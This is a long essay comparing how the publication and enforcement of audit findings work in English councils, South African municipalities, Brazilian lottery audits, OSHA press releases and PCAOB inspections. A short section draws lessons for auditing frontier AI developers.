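|---|---|
| 2015-16 | 97% |
| 2019-20 | 45% |
| 2020-21 | 9% |
| 2021-22 | 12% |
| 2022-23 | 1% |

The small rise in 2021-22 is weak evidence of a recovery, since auditors had two months longer than the year before. In November 2022, 632 opinions from all years were still outstanding. A former public auditor writing in The MJ warned that the backlog could reach 1,000, more than double the number of audits due in a year.

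The delays followed the 2015 closure of the Audit Commission, a public body that oversaw local audit. From 2018-19 councils appointed private firms, either directly or through a national scheme, and several organisations shared the job of regulating them. The National Audit Office's *Progress update timeliness of local auditor reporting* (2023) adds that the government had tightened the timetable from 2017-18, hoping that earlier accounts would attract more public interest. The audits were also growing, according to the article in The MJ, because regulators demanded more of auditors, who in turn asked more of councils and needed more help from specialists in pensions and property values.

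In Nottingham, the delay meant that auditors were still finishing their work on 2018/19 while the energy company's losses continued. The delay was much longer in Croydon. Grant Thornton's *The Audit Findings Report for London Borough of Croydon* (2024) covers the year that ended in March 2020, but the firm completed it about four years late, on 14 March 2024. The report includes an appendix on whether the council had followed the previous year's recommendations, the kind of check that Schedule 7 lacks.

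An auditor can issue a public interest report promptly even when the audit itself is late. Grant Thornton issued its first report on Croydon more than three years before it finished auditing the same period, because it already knew that the council was in trouble. The audit backlog does most harm where an audit would have been the first chance to find a problem.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

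In July 2024 the government announced that it would set statutory "backstop" dates by which councils had to publish audited accounts for each overdue year. It also publishes lists of the bodies that miss them. An auditor who runs out of time can issue a disclaimed opinion, which gives no view on whether the accounts are right. The backstops therefore reduce the backlog partly by abandoning old audits. This has some merit, because auditors still working through accounts from four years ago have less time for current ones. But any problem that the abandoned audits would have revealed stays hidden unless it turns up later.

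The government introduced a more lasting reform in a July 2025 bill, which became the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026. Its main change to auditing is a new public body, the Local Audit Office. Councils will no longer choose their own auditors, and the Office can audit them itself or leave the work to registered firms. The Office will also replace the head of the NAO as author of the code that local auditors follow, and it must publish a yearly summary of inspections of the registered firms.

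Two of the changes affect public interest reports directly. Auditors will have to send each report and statutory recommendation to the Office as well as to the minister, so one body should finally be able to keep a full count. The Office will also pay the auditor's reasonable costs, after inviting the council to comment, so the auditor will no longer have to claim the money from the council it has just criticised. This removes one reason to hesitate before issuing a report, but the legal risk remains.

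Most of these provisions were not yet in force in July 2026. When they take effect, the amendments to Schedule 7 will leave the council's own duties as they were in 2014.

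## South Africa's Auditor-General before and after it gained power to enforce

English law makes a council discuss a public interest report but does not make it keep the promises it makes in reply. South Africa had a similar gap until April 2019, when its Auditor-General, the country's supreme audit institution, gained the power to order officials to deal with certain problems and, as a last resort, to make them repay lost money personally. It continued to publish its findings, so the change allows a rough comparison between publication alone and publication backed by enforcement.

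### The record before 2019

The Auditor-General audits government departments, state-owned companies and municipalities. A body gets a clean audit if its accounts are reliable and the auditors find no serious problem with its performance report or its compliance with the law. If the accounts are reliable but the auditors find a serious problem with either the report or compliance, it gets an "unqualified opinion with findings". The worst result is a disclaimed opinion, which auditors give when they lack evidence for most of the accounts.

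Before 2019 the Auditor-General could only report problems and recommend improvements. Following its recommendations was largely voluntary, according to *The Auditor-General's new teeth in action*, a commentary from the Dullah Omar Institute, a South African research centre. Politicsweb's *No more ignoring the Auditor-General's recommendations* (2019) describes at least five years of warnings about worsening results. In 2017-18 the share of clean audits at national level fell from 30 to 23 per cent. "Fruitless and wasteful" spending, meaning money spent in vain that reasonable care would have saved, more than tripled to R2.5 billion. The Auditor-General blamed the decline in clean audits mainly on disregard for its recommendations.

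The Auditor-General of South Africa's *Consolidated General Report on Local Government Audit Outcomes 2024-25* lists five municipalities that had received an unqualified opinion with findings for at least 19 years in a row. SAnews' *New audit law to hold accounting officers liable* (2018) reported that Kimi Makwetu, the Auditor-General when Parliament changed the law, expected the new powers to let his office hold the responsible officials to account.

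### From notice to certificate of debt

The *Public Audit Amendment Act, 2018* limits the new powers to cases of "material irregularity". This means a breach of the law, fraud, theft or a breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to look after other people's money or interests) that auditors identify during an audit. It must also have caused, or be likely to cause, a significant financial loss, the loss or misuse of an important public resource, or serious harm to the public or a public body. A foolish but lawful contract does not qualify, and neither does a paperwork breach that harms nobody. The audit office's slides *PAA amendments* explain that officials must still prevent and deal with all irregularities, including those that are not material.

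The Act and the Auditor-General of South Africa's *Material Irregularity Regulations* (2019) set out the process:

1. The Auditor-General notifies the accounting officer in writing as soon as it suspects or identifies a material irregularity. In a municipality, the accounting officer is the municipal manager, who runs the administration.
2. The accounting officer replies with evidence of what they have done to stop the problem, recover any loss, deal with those responsible and prevent a repeat. The Auditor-General sets the deadline, since the regulations contain no standard one. If no reply arrives, it can assume that the officer has not taken appropriate steps.
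3. The Auditor-General can then put recommendations in the audit report, with a deadline. It can also refer a suspected irregularity to another public body, such as the police, which must report back on its investigation.
4. If the officer does not carry out the recommendations, the Auditor-General must order binding remedial action. Where the state has lost money, the order must tell the officer to work out the amount and recover it from the person responsible.
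5. If the officer does not carry out that order either, the Auditor-General can issue a certificate of debt, which requires the officer to repay the loss personally. The officer first has 20 days to object in writing, and can then address an advisory committee that includes a lawyer and a registered auditor.

If the officer works for a municipality, the mayor has to collect the debt. The Auditor-General sends a copy of the certificate to the relevant legislature, so the penalty becomes public as well.

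Certificates apply only to financial losses. If a municipality lets sewage into a river without losing money, the Auditor-General cannot bill the responsible official, but it can inform the official's political superiors or the legislature, or take legal action.

The process is slow even when it works as intended. Thomas Mamogwe, an official in the audit office, said that auditors make recommendations in the first year and order binding action in the second, and that a certificate of debt can follow after that. Qoyo (2026), in *AGSA warns against reliance on certificates of debt for municipal accountability*, reports that he told provincial legislators a certificate "means the system has failed", because a mayor or provincial minister should have stepped in earlier.

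### One certificate in seven years

The first certificate concerned water deliveries. In June 2018 Ngaka Modiri Molema, a district municipality in North West province, hired a company to supply water by tanker during a drought. The company charged for too many hours and kilometres over three financial years, and auditors repeatedly reported this. The municipal manager acknowledged the findings but did not introduce effective controls or recover the money, according to the Dullah Omar Institute.

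Tsakani Maluleke, Makwetu's successor, announced the first certificate of debt to a parliamentary committee on 14 November 2025 (Ndenze, 2025, *AG issues first certificate of debt to force municipal manager to pay*). The municipal manager owed R4.6 million plus interest, according to Business Day (2025). By then, the powers had been in force for more than six and a half years.

A certificate does not guarantee that the municipality gets its money back. The Dullah Omar Institute says collection could be long and contested, much like enforcing a court order against someone's property. It also says that a manager who leaves before the Auditor-General issues a certificate no longer has to carry out the remedial action, and that some municipalities have rotated managers to exploit this. The regulations on certificates do cover former accounting officers, so leaving may not always fully protect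 a manager. But a new manager usually gets a reasonable period to act, which delays the process further.

By June 2026 the Auditor-General had issued only one certificate. Mamogwe explained that each one involves legal costs and procedures, and that the office uses the power cautiously. The office also has trouble collecting its own audit fees, of which municipalities owed R518 million in November 2025.

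A second certificate may follow in Mangaung, the metropolitan municipality that includes Bloemfontein. Maluleke has notified its manager that she is considering one (TimesLIVE, *Mangaung municipal manager Sello More on brink of being issued certificate*, 2026). Business Day (2026) reported that her office had identified 27 material irregularities there, including 12 with estimated losses of R112 million. One of her officials told MPs that managers did not investigate the misconduct and poor performance that auditors kept reporting, which created "a culture of impunity". If officials in Mangaung still expected no consequences seven years after the law changed, the threat of a certificate had done little to deter them.

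### Cases resolved and money saved

The Auditor-General of South Africa had identified 516 material irregularities in local government since April 2019 and counted 261 of them, or 51 per cent, as resolved. It had used its expanded powers, or was deciding whether to use them, in 158 cases. Three of these were moving towards a certificate of debt.

If the 158 is a running total, at least 103 of the resolved cases never reached that stage. Some officials probably acted because they knew what could come next. Others may have acted because a letter addressed to them about one specific loss is harder to ignore than a paragraph in a long audit report. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, auditors could get some of the benefit without any power to punish.

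The financial results are less impressive. The Auditor-General estimated that 305 of the municipal cases involved losses of R10.23 billion. It put the amount recovered, in the process of being recovered or prevented at R1.69 billion, about a sixth of that. This total combines money already recovered with prevented losses, which depend on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Mondaq breaks down an earlier total of R3.47 billion from the Auditor-General's annual report, of which R1.55 billion had been recovered and R1.14 billion was still being pursued.

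The Auditor-General reported that R2.41 billion in losses had been prevented or recovered at national and provincial bodies, according to SAnews' *Government urged to strengthen accountability*. It also reported 161 material irregularities at these bodies, with an estimated loss of R9.1 billion, according to *Five things you need to know about government audit outcomes* (Chabalala, 2026). The Auditor-General produces the estimates of both losses and savings, and has an interest in showing that its powers work.

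The Special Investigating Unit, a state anti-corruption agency, told Parliament that it had received 32 of the Auditor-General's cases, finished eight and recovered more than R6.3 million (Polity, 2026). This is far less than the Auditor-General's totals, but it covers only cases referred to one agency, which needs a proclamation from the president before it can investigate. Many of the referrals were also recent. By September 2025 the unit had received only 19, and the priority crimes police had received another 21 (Maqhina, 2025). The unit's figures therefore cannot be used to verify the Auditor-General's larger estimates.

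Outside observers have mostly assessed the powers or the general audit results, not the claimed savings. The Dullah Omar Institute sees the first certificate as a shift towards real personal accountability, but thinks its practical value depends on whether the money is collected. *Outa warns of entrenched S African municipal crisis* (Shomolekae, 2026) reports that the Organisation Undoing Tax Abuse, a civil society group, regards the 2024-25 municipal results as evidence of an entrenched crisis.

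### What the comparison can show

General audit results remained poor after the law changed. Only 39 municipalities, or 15 per cent, got a clean audit in 2024-25, and they managed about 8 per cent of local government spending. There had been 41 the year before, according to The Citizen's *‘Same story year after year’*. Seventy-two municipalities had better results than in 2020-21, 38 had worse results and 145 had the same result. Auditors found serious breaches of the law at 78 per cent of municipalities in all four years from 2021-22.

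Municipal irregular spending (spending that broke the rules, whether or not the money was lost) was R40.14 billion in 2024-25 and R145.21 billion over the four years.

National and provincial bodies did better, with 151 of 417 getting clean audits, according to The Citizen's *AG states 88% of government expenditure under control of mismanaged departments*. That is 36 per cent, compared with the 23 per cent reported at national level for 2017-18, although the two figures may not cover the same bodies. Their irregular spending fell from R49.5 billion to R42.5 billion in a year. But the total excluded about R32 billion still under review, and Maluleke warned against changing the rules to reduce the amounts disclosed. A fall in reported irregular spending could therefore reflect a change in reporting.

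The clearest municipal improvement was in disclaimed opinions, the worst audit outcome, which fell from 35 in 2019-20 to eight in 2024-25. The share of municipalities submitting their accounts on time also rose, from 92 per cent in 2021-22 to 98 per cent in 2024-25. The Auditor-General of South Africa says the new process helped with both, along with pressure and support from national and provincial government. That seems plausible, since it is easy to tell whether a manager has submitted the accounts and who is responsible if they are missing.

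North West shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the powers. Its disclaimed opinions fell from nine to one after 2020-21. But the province had placed eight municipalities, including Ngaka Modiri Molema, under administration in 2018, and at least 13 came under formal intervention in 2020, according to The Citizen's *North West audit outcomes improve, but no clean sweep*. In 2026 the finance minister temporarily withheld central funding from 12 municipalities in the province. Six were still on the list in late July because they had been slow to deal with improper spending and discipline those responsible, according to SAnews' *North West welcomes release of withheld equitable share funds* (2026). A manager who cleaned up the accounts could have been responding to any of these pressures.

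Comparing kinds of finding within the same period is more informative. Auditors published both ordinary breaches and material irregularities, but could compel action only on material irregularities. About half of these were resolved, while ordinary breaches recurred almost everywhere. This suggests that enforcement had an effect beyond that of publication. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the resolution figure counts individual cases and the recurrence figure counts municipalities with any serious breach. Auditors also give material irregularities more attention, which may itself help get them resolved. A better test would compare similar irregularities just above and just below the threshold for using the powers.

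### Why general results stayed poor

Material irregularities are a small part of what auditors find. Kannaland, a small municipality in the Western Cape, had one material irregularity in 2024-25 and 28 findings of serious non-compliance with the law. If its manager had resolved the irregularity, the other findings would have remained.

In Matjhabeng, a Free State municipality, auditors found that a consultant had received R253.6 million in commission on revenue it had not generated. The municipality hired the consultant for two years in 2018, then kept it on month to month until February 2025, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Mathjabeng in financial freefall* (2026). Auditors also could not confirm R1.28 billion of water and electricity revenue because the municipality billed customers from estimates rather than meter readings, a problem that recovering the consultant's fees would not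 fix.

Many municipalities also rely on the audit to correct their accounts. In 2024-25, 76 per cent submitted financial statements with material errors. Only 24 per cent would have received an unqualified opinion on what they first submitted, but 61 per cent received one after auditors let them correct their statements. Municipalities spent R1.61 billion on financial reporting consultants that year, and 61 per cent of those using consultants still submitted material errors in the areas the consultants had worked on. A municipality can therefore get a better audit opinion without improving its bookkeeping.

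Officials often leave before they can fix much. Since 2021 Kannaland has had four municipal managers and six chief financial officers, according to Qoyo. The Auditor-General of South Africa cites such instability, slow replies from officials and long investigations as reasons the process "is not yet having the desired impact".

The certificate of debt also targets administrators, though mayors and councillors influence who gets hired and which contracts go ahead. The Dullah Omar Institute objects that the law leaves these politicians largely untouched. Maluleke says the new powers have led Parliament to call municipalities including Johannesburg and eThekwini to account, according to SABC News' *Municipalities need reform to deal with Eskom debt* (2026). But most municipalities answer mainly to their own councils, and councils have continued to write off improper spending instead of investigating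 it and recovering the money. Kannaland's mayor and councillors noted the 2023-24 audit report but passed no resolution.

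## Brazil's lottery audits and other measured effects of publicity

South Africa's Auditor-General published its findings throughout, so its record cannot show the effect of publication alone. A lottery in Brazil and a threshold for workplace fines in the United States provide better evidence of that effect, because they created similar groups that differed in when, or whether, the public learned about their faults.

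Publicity can lead the audited body to correct its faults and behave better in future. It can also deter misconduct by other bodies that fear being exposed next. Correction and deterrence can differ greatly in size, so they need to be measured separately. Even for the audited body, the studies described here mostly measure later conduct and do not count how often a mayor finished the road or returned the money that an auditor had asked about.

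### How the lottery works

Brazilian municipalities receive millions of dollars a year from the federal government for schools, health care and sanitation. Elected mayors and local councils decide how to spend the money, with little federal oversight. In 2003 the government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva began choosing municipalities by lot and auditing their use of these funds. The agency that runs the program, the Controladoria Geral da União (CGU), holds the draw in public alongside the national lottery and invites journalists, political parties and civil society groups to watch. It started with 26 municipalities, one from each state, and later drew 50 or 60 at a time. Only the largest cities are exempt.

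The CGU then sends 10 to 15 auditors to each municipality for a week or two. They examine the accounts, check that public works exist and hear complaints from residents. In São Francisco do Conde, Bahia, they found that the municipality had paid a firm R$5 million for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The firm had no construction experience and had paid another company R$1.8 million to do the work. It later emerged that the firm had given the mayor's family a flat worth R$600,000.

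The CGU sends each report to prosecutors, the federal audit court and the municipal council. It also posts a summary online and gives it to the media.

Auditors usually go where they suspect trouble, so audited places would tend to look worse than others whatever the audits achieved. The CGU avoids this problem by choosing municipalities by lottery, which should make the audited and unaudited groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the audits are the likely cause.

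But the CGU publishes its findings on every municipality it audits, so the lottery assigns the audit and the publicity together. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan describe the ideal experiment, in which auditors examine every municipality but release the results in only a random subset. They call this unethical and politically unfeasible, so they instead compared municipalities audited before an election with those audited after it.

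### What voters did with the findings

The CGU released reports on 376 municipalities before the local elections of October 2004 and on another 300 afterwards. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so Ferraz and Finan kept only the 373 municipalities with first-term mayors, who could run again. Voters could learn the findings before the election in 205 of these municipalities but not in the other 168. Because the CGU eventually audited both groups, the researchers knew how corrupt each mayor's administration was, even where people had voted without the findings.

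The count covered three kinds of violation: fraud in awarding contracts, diversion of public money, and paying above the market price. Auditors found at least one violation in 73 per cent of the municipalities, and the average was 1.74 per municipality.

On average, mayors whose audits came out before the election won re-election 3.6 percentage points less often than those whose audits came out afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. An effect appeared when Ferraz and Finan grouped the mayors by the number of violations auditors had found. When the findings came out before the election, about 53 per cent of mayors with no violations won another term, compared with about 20 per cent of those with three. When they came out afterwards, the rate stayed near 40 per cent at almost every level of corruption.

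In the preferred estimate, publication before the vote lowered the chance of re-election for a mayor with two violations by seven percentage points, from about 41% to about 34%. For mayors with three violations, the reduction was almost 14 points. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and to have punished only mayors who were more corrupt than they expected.

This estimate leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. When they are included, the effect of each additional violation falls by almost half and could easily be due to chance. Even when they are left out, a result this large would turn up nearly one time in ten if publication had no effect. The pattern is plausible, but 373 mayors is a small sample to divide into groups.

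Local radio appears to have increased the effect of publication on elections. Few Brazilians in small towns read newspapers, and radio hosts often took calls about bad services and corruption, though only about a quarter of the municipalities had their own AM station. When auditors found three violations, publication reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points in municipalities with one local station and by less than four in those with none. Radio also helped mayors when auditors found no corruption, with publication raising their chance of re-election by 17 points in municipalities with a station.

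Towns did not get radio stations by lottery, so those with stations may differ in other ways that affect how people vote. Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in income, literacy, population density and political competition, and the result held.

Rival politicians also spread the findings. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the challenger described the audit in pamphlets and on a large screen in the town centre, and won by 200 votes. The defeated mayor blamed the CGU for the loss.

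### What mayors did afterwards

Voting out a corrupt mayor does not by itself reduce corruption, since the next mayor may be no better. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) therefore examines what auditors found when they returned to a municipality. By February 2015 the CGU had audited 1,949 municipalities, and the lottery had picked 14 per cent of them more than once. Within each draw from 2006 to 2013, the study compares municipalities on their first audit with those audited before.

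Auditors found about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. They found no clear change in mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork or poorly stored medical equipment.

The effect on corruption is modest in money terms. An average municipality in the sample received R$15 million a year in federal transfers. In a sample of reports, auditors found that 30 per cent of the money they examined had been lost. At that rate, the average municipality would lose R$4.5 million a year. A 7.9 per cent reduction would save about R$355,000 of this and leave annual losses of more than R$4.1 million. This calculation assumes that losses fall in proportion to the number of corrupt acts, which would be wrong if mayors gave up only the small ones.

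Audits also affected neighbouring municipalities. For each neighbour that the CGU had already audited, corruption in a municipality was 7.5 per cent lower if that municipality had its own AM radio station and 10.4 per cent lower if it had local television. Avis and colleagues found no such effect in municipalities without local media. Including the effect on neighbours raises the estimated saving to about R$567,000 per municipality.

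This is the best Brazilian evidence on publicity itself, because the earlier audit took place somewhere else and a mayor could have learned from it only through the news or personal contacts. One local blog claimed that when the radio announced the arrest of the mayor of Satubinha in 2010, the mayor of a neighbouring town left in a small plane for fear of being next.

Mayors also respond to the threat of an audit. In May 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen by lot, in a year's time. This temporarily raised their annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) found that the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15. It found no evidence, however, that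 the threat improved basic health services or made officials follow the rules on who could receive cash transfers.

A mayor could reduce the number of offences that auditors find by hiding them better. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as a shift to other types of corruption or to parts of the budget where it is harder to detect, and found none. Mayors could also avoid scrutiny by taking on fewer projects. *Estimating the nature of political corruption* (Ramos, 2018) found that Brazilian mayors facing a higher risk of an audit asked for less money for infrastructure projects. If those projects were useful, this way of getting a cleaner record harmed residents.

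### Voters and legal penalties

A mayor may fear an audit because it could lead to lost votes or a court case. The police and prosecutors also use the CGU's reports, and an earlier audit made later legal action against corruption about 20 per cent more likely, or 35 per cent in municipalities with a local court. The overall increase was only half a percentage point, equivalent to about 30 police operations or convictions on top of 140.

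To divide the effect between voters and legal penalties, Avis and colleagues built a model of how much effort a mayor puts into diverting money. In slightly simplified notation, the effort of a second-term mayor is:

e₂ = (1 − b₀L) / (2b₁L)

Here L is the legal risk from each unit of effort, and it rises with the mayor's own estimate of the chance of an audit. The terms b₀ and b₁ set the size of the punishment, and b₁ sets the part that grows with the amount of corruption. When L rises, the numerator shrinks and the denominator grows, so the mayor steals less.

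A first-term mayor also has an election to lose:

e₁ = (1 − b₀L − E) / (2b₁L)

E is the electoral loss a mayor expects from corruption. It depends on how likely voters are to find out and how much the mayor values another term. Second-term mayors cannot stand again, so E is missing from their equation. Comparing them with first-term mayors therefore helps separate the fear of voters from the fear of punishment. The model also allows for voters replacing corrupt mayors with more honest ones.

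Mayors do not know how many lotteries the CGU will hold during their term, so in the model they learn the risk of being audited from experience. Each audit of their own municipality raises their estimate of that risk, and so does each audit of a neighbouring municipality if local media report it.

In the model, the threat of legal penalties accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption, and voters account for just over a quarter. This may be because voters usually did not learn how corrupt their mayor was, even after an audit. Their estimated chance of finding out was about 10 per cent with an audit and about 1.5 per cent without one.

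Simpler comparisons support the same conclusion. In some municipalities, the CGU audited the same mayor twice in one term, before voters could remove anyone. Corruption there was still 12.7 per cent lower than in municipalities on their first audit. Second-term mayors responded about as much as first-term mayors, although they could not run again for the same office.

The 72 per cent figure is less precise than it looks. In the simpler comparisons, replacing corrupt mayors accounts for a reduction of only about two percentage points, but the margin of error allows for as much as 15. The "legal" category also includes other costs that do not come from voters, such as damage to a mayor's reputation, some of which publicity causes. Prosecutors, however, receive the reports directly and would still have them if the CGU published nothing.

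### Why other studies found less

Puerto Rico has routinely audited its municipalities since the 1950s, publishing the results and sending them to the media (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009, *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?*). *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) used audits from several electoral terms and found considerably less corruption in municipalities where an audit was published shortly before an election. Voters re-elected the mayors of those municipalities more often, but later audits there showed no lasting reduction in corruption.

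*The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2011), an earlier version of the research, offers an explanation. Voters cannot watch what a mayor does, so they judge by reputation. A mayor who knows that a report is due before the election behaves well and earns a better reputation, which lets the mayor take more in the next term. The audit had selected politicians who respond to being watched, and they may be no more honest when nobody is watching.

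Results from Puerto Rico also complicate the evidence on how audits affect neighbouring municipalities. Reported corruption was about 30 per cent higher in municipalities where two-thirds of the adjacent ones had an audit just before an election. Some corruption may have moved from audited municipalities to their neighbours. Whatever the reason, the deterrence seen in Brazil may not occur everywhere.

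A different doubt comes from the Metaketa trials, a set of coordinated experiments that found no evidence overall that typical non-partisan information campaigns affect how people vote. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of these studies, which gave voters information about their politicians. The researchers worked in six developing countries, according to William & Mary, the university of two of the researchers. In Uganda, for example, they sent voters text messages about how well local politicians governed. They registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

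On average, Ferraz and Finan also found no clear effect on re-election in Brazil. A clear effect appeared only when they took account of how much corruption the auditors had reported. That effect depends on a few subgroups in one election, while the Metaketa result comes from several countries. The Metaketa trials are therefore considerable evidence against expecting ordinary voters to punish a bad audit.

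The news also reached people differently. A text message arrives once, privately, from an organisation with no stake in the election. In Brazil, radio presenters could repeat an official finding for weeks, and the mayor's opponents had a strong incentive to do the same. Paula Pickering, one of the Metaketa researchers, suggested that information needs to matter to voters, concern their own area, and cover particular politicians they know too little about. A CGU report on a named mayor's fake receipts fits that description better than a general score for local services.

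Officials' conduct can improve even if votes do not change. The Metaketa trials measured how voters responded, while Avis and colleagues estimated that most of the fall in corruption came from mayors' fear of consequences other than losing votes. If that estimate is roughly right, much of the improvement in Brazil would have happened even with completely indifferent voters, provided that mayors still heard about the audits and feared the courts.

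The gains may have faded in Puerto Rico because audits there were predictable. A mayor could see roughly when the next one was due and behave accordingly, whereas a Brazilian mayor could be audited after any lottery draw. This is a guess, since the two programmes differ in many other ways, including their courts and politics. Bobonis and colleagues themselves emphasise timing and recommend releasing audit results when they are most relevant.

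### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The studies of mayors don't show whether publicity affects private companies, which have no voters. The best evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about serious offenders. The policy required a release whenever the fine reached $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

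*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cut-off for press releases as a substitute for a lottery. For example, inspectors might find violations at two factories and fine one $39,000 and the other $41,000. The penalties are almost the same, but only the larger one leads to a press release. If many such pairs are otherwise similar, a difference in what happens around them afterwards is probably due to the publicity. This comes closer than the Brazilian lottery to separating the effect of publicity from that of inspection, because factories on both sides of the cut-off were inspected.

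Johnson distinguishes "specific deterrence", the effect on the firm named in a release, from "general deterrence", the effect on firms that want to avoid a release of their own. The main published result concerns general deterrence. After a release, nearby workplaces in the same industry complied substantially better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Their managers were likely to see the story and recognise themselves in it. *Study*, an article in the builders' magazine JLC, reports that these workplaces improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

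OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The figure is so high because one news story can reach many workplaces at once, while an inspector visits them one at a time. OSHA still needs its inspectors, because each release reports on an inspection, and other employers worry about it only because they might be inspected too.

Johnson finds evidence that employers acted mainly to avoid costly reactions from workers. Workers who read that a similar plant nearby is dangerous may ask for more pay, complain or look for another job. The effect may therefore depend on strong unions and a working local press. Both have declined in the United States, which could make the releases less effective, according to an American Economic Association article on the study. Johnson suggests that social media might fill part of the gap.

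### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

An adverse audit finding about one frontier AI developer would reach the others within hours, because these companies watch one another closely. In Brazil, by contrast, a mayor needed a local radio station to learn about an audit in a neighboring municipality.

AI developers' staff may also have the kind of influence that Johnson describes. Experienced AI researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so an employer has reason to care what they think of a bad audit. But a worker who reads about an unguarded machine fears being injured, while a weakness in a system for monitoring AI agents mostly endangers other people. Staff who own shares in the company may also prefer that the weakness get little attention.

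The strongest evidence is that publicity deters other firms, but there are far fewer AI developers to deter. One OSHA press release had the same effect as 210 inspections because many similar employers could read it. If there are six frontier developers, a finding about one can influence only five others, and auditors could examine all six. Most of the benefit would have to come from the audited company correcting its own faults, which these studies hardly measure. Published audits of AI products test this more directly.

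The effect of audits also depends on the kind of fault. In Brazil, audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement, and a higher risk of audit did not improve health services. A mayor can decide to stop taking bribes, but running a clinic well requires skill, staff and money. Many faults in an AI company also take more than a decision to fix. A developer whose tests miss dangerous behaviour may want to fix them but not know how, and fear of exposure would not provide that knowledge.

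Brazilian mayors also had to worry about prosecutors, and that worry seems to explain most of the audits' effect. Diverting public money is a crime, but an AI developer with a weak safeguard may be breaking no law, in which case a prosecutor could not act on an adverse finding. Like the Brazilian audits, OSHA's press releases reported violations of existing rules, and readers could judge how serious the violations were from the fines.

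The unpredictability of Brazil's audits would be easier to copy. A lottery to choose among six companies would achieve little, but an auditor could choose at random which models, safeguards or weeks to examine. The CGU similarly picks at random which projects to inspect within each municipality. Puerto Rico's experience suggests why this might help, since a developer that knew the date and subject of its next audit could prepare for it and relax afterwards.

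Researchers could not repeat these studies on frontier AI developers, because there are too few developers to divide into two groups and compare. Ferraz and Finan studied 373 mayors and still got imprecise results. To learn whether publication makes AI companies safer, researchers will have to follow individual findings and check whether each fault was fixed.

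## Regimes that hold findings back: audit firms, nuclear plants and privacy assessments

OSHA's press releases influenced employers that inspectors had not visited, which private findings could not have done. But secrecy also has advantages, because auditors learn much from what people volunteer, and staff may admit less if they expect their admissions to end up in the news. Keeping a finding private can also be a reward for fixing the problem.

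The regulator of American accounting firms uses secrecy to reward firms for fixing problems. It withholds some criticisms for a year and never publishes those that the firm deals with in time. The nuclear industry's own reviewers keep their findings private permanently so that plant staff will speak freely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices companies' privacy promises, made Facebook hire an outside firm to assess its privacy controls every two years, but few outsiders could read the results.

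### The two parts of an inspection report

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Before then, accounting firms reviewed one another and kept the details private. J. Robert Brown Jr., then a PCAOB board member, recalled after a conference in December 2020 that critics had suspected the firms of trading favours.

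PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits, as well as its quality control system, meaning the training, supervision and internal checks that should make all its audits reliable. Part I of the inspection report, which is public, covers audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, other breaches of auditing standards, and possible breaches of independence rules. It does not name the companies whose audits went wrong, a choice the Board made early on, according to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*.

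Part II contains any criticisms of the firm's quality control system. Section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that created the PCAOB, keeps these criticisms private unless the firm fails to address them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months. A reader can therefore learn that a firm performed several audits badly without learning that inspectors blame its training.

The process takes much longer than 12 months. In an example from 2026 PCAOB staff slides, inspectors examine audits of companies' 2024 accounts in mid-2025 and date their report March 2026. The firm then has until March 2027 to show what it has fixed. The staff assess its evidence and the Board rules on each criticism, ideally by July 2027. The firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review an adverse ruling in private. If the SEC lets the ruling stand, the PCAOB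 publishes the criticism. The Board has historically ruled between four months and three years after the repair deadline, so its ruling in this example could come as late as 2030.

A firm can also satisfy the Board without fully solving the problem. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains that the Board looks for good faith and "reasonable progress". The staff ask whether the firm changed anything, whether the change addresses the criticism, and whether it works or can be expected to. Strong efforts can count in the firm's favour even if the next inspection finds the same kind of fault. Brown pointed out that the law gives a firm a reason to fix what Part II criticises but does not require it to.

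### How often firms satisfied the Board

In 2024 the Board ruled on firms' responses to 101 inspection reports, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). It found that firms had dealt with every criticism in about 66 per cent of these reports and had failed to deal with at least one in the rest. A failure rate of about a third is high, given that firms had a year to act and had submitted an average of two drafts for the staff's comments.

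The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a 2026 staff paper that the Board has not endorsed, gives an unusual view of which remediation efforts passed and failed at 34 firms. Firms tended to succeed when they introduced compulsory templates, hired experienced outside partners to review audits, or moved work away from overloaded staff. Others fell short after repeating old training or saying, without evidence, that they already followed the rules. At one firm, only two of the seven partners who review colleagues' audits attended the training meant to improve those reviews.

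Firms were far more likely to satisfy the Board on a new criticism than on one that inspectors had raised before. The threat of publication may be less effective at getting firms to fix hard problems than easy ones. The difference could also reflect the Board's stricter standard for repeated criticisms.

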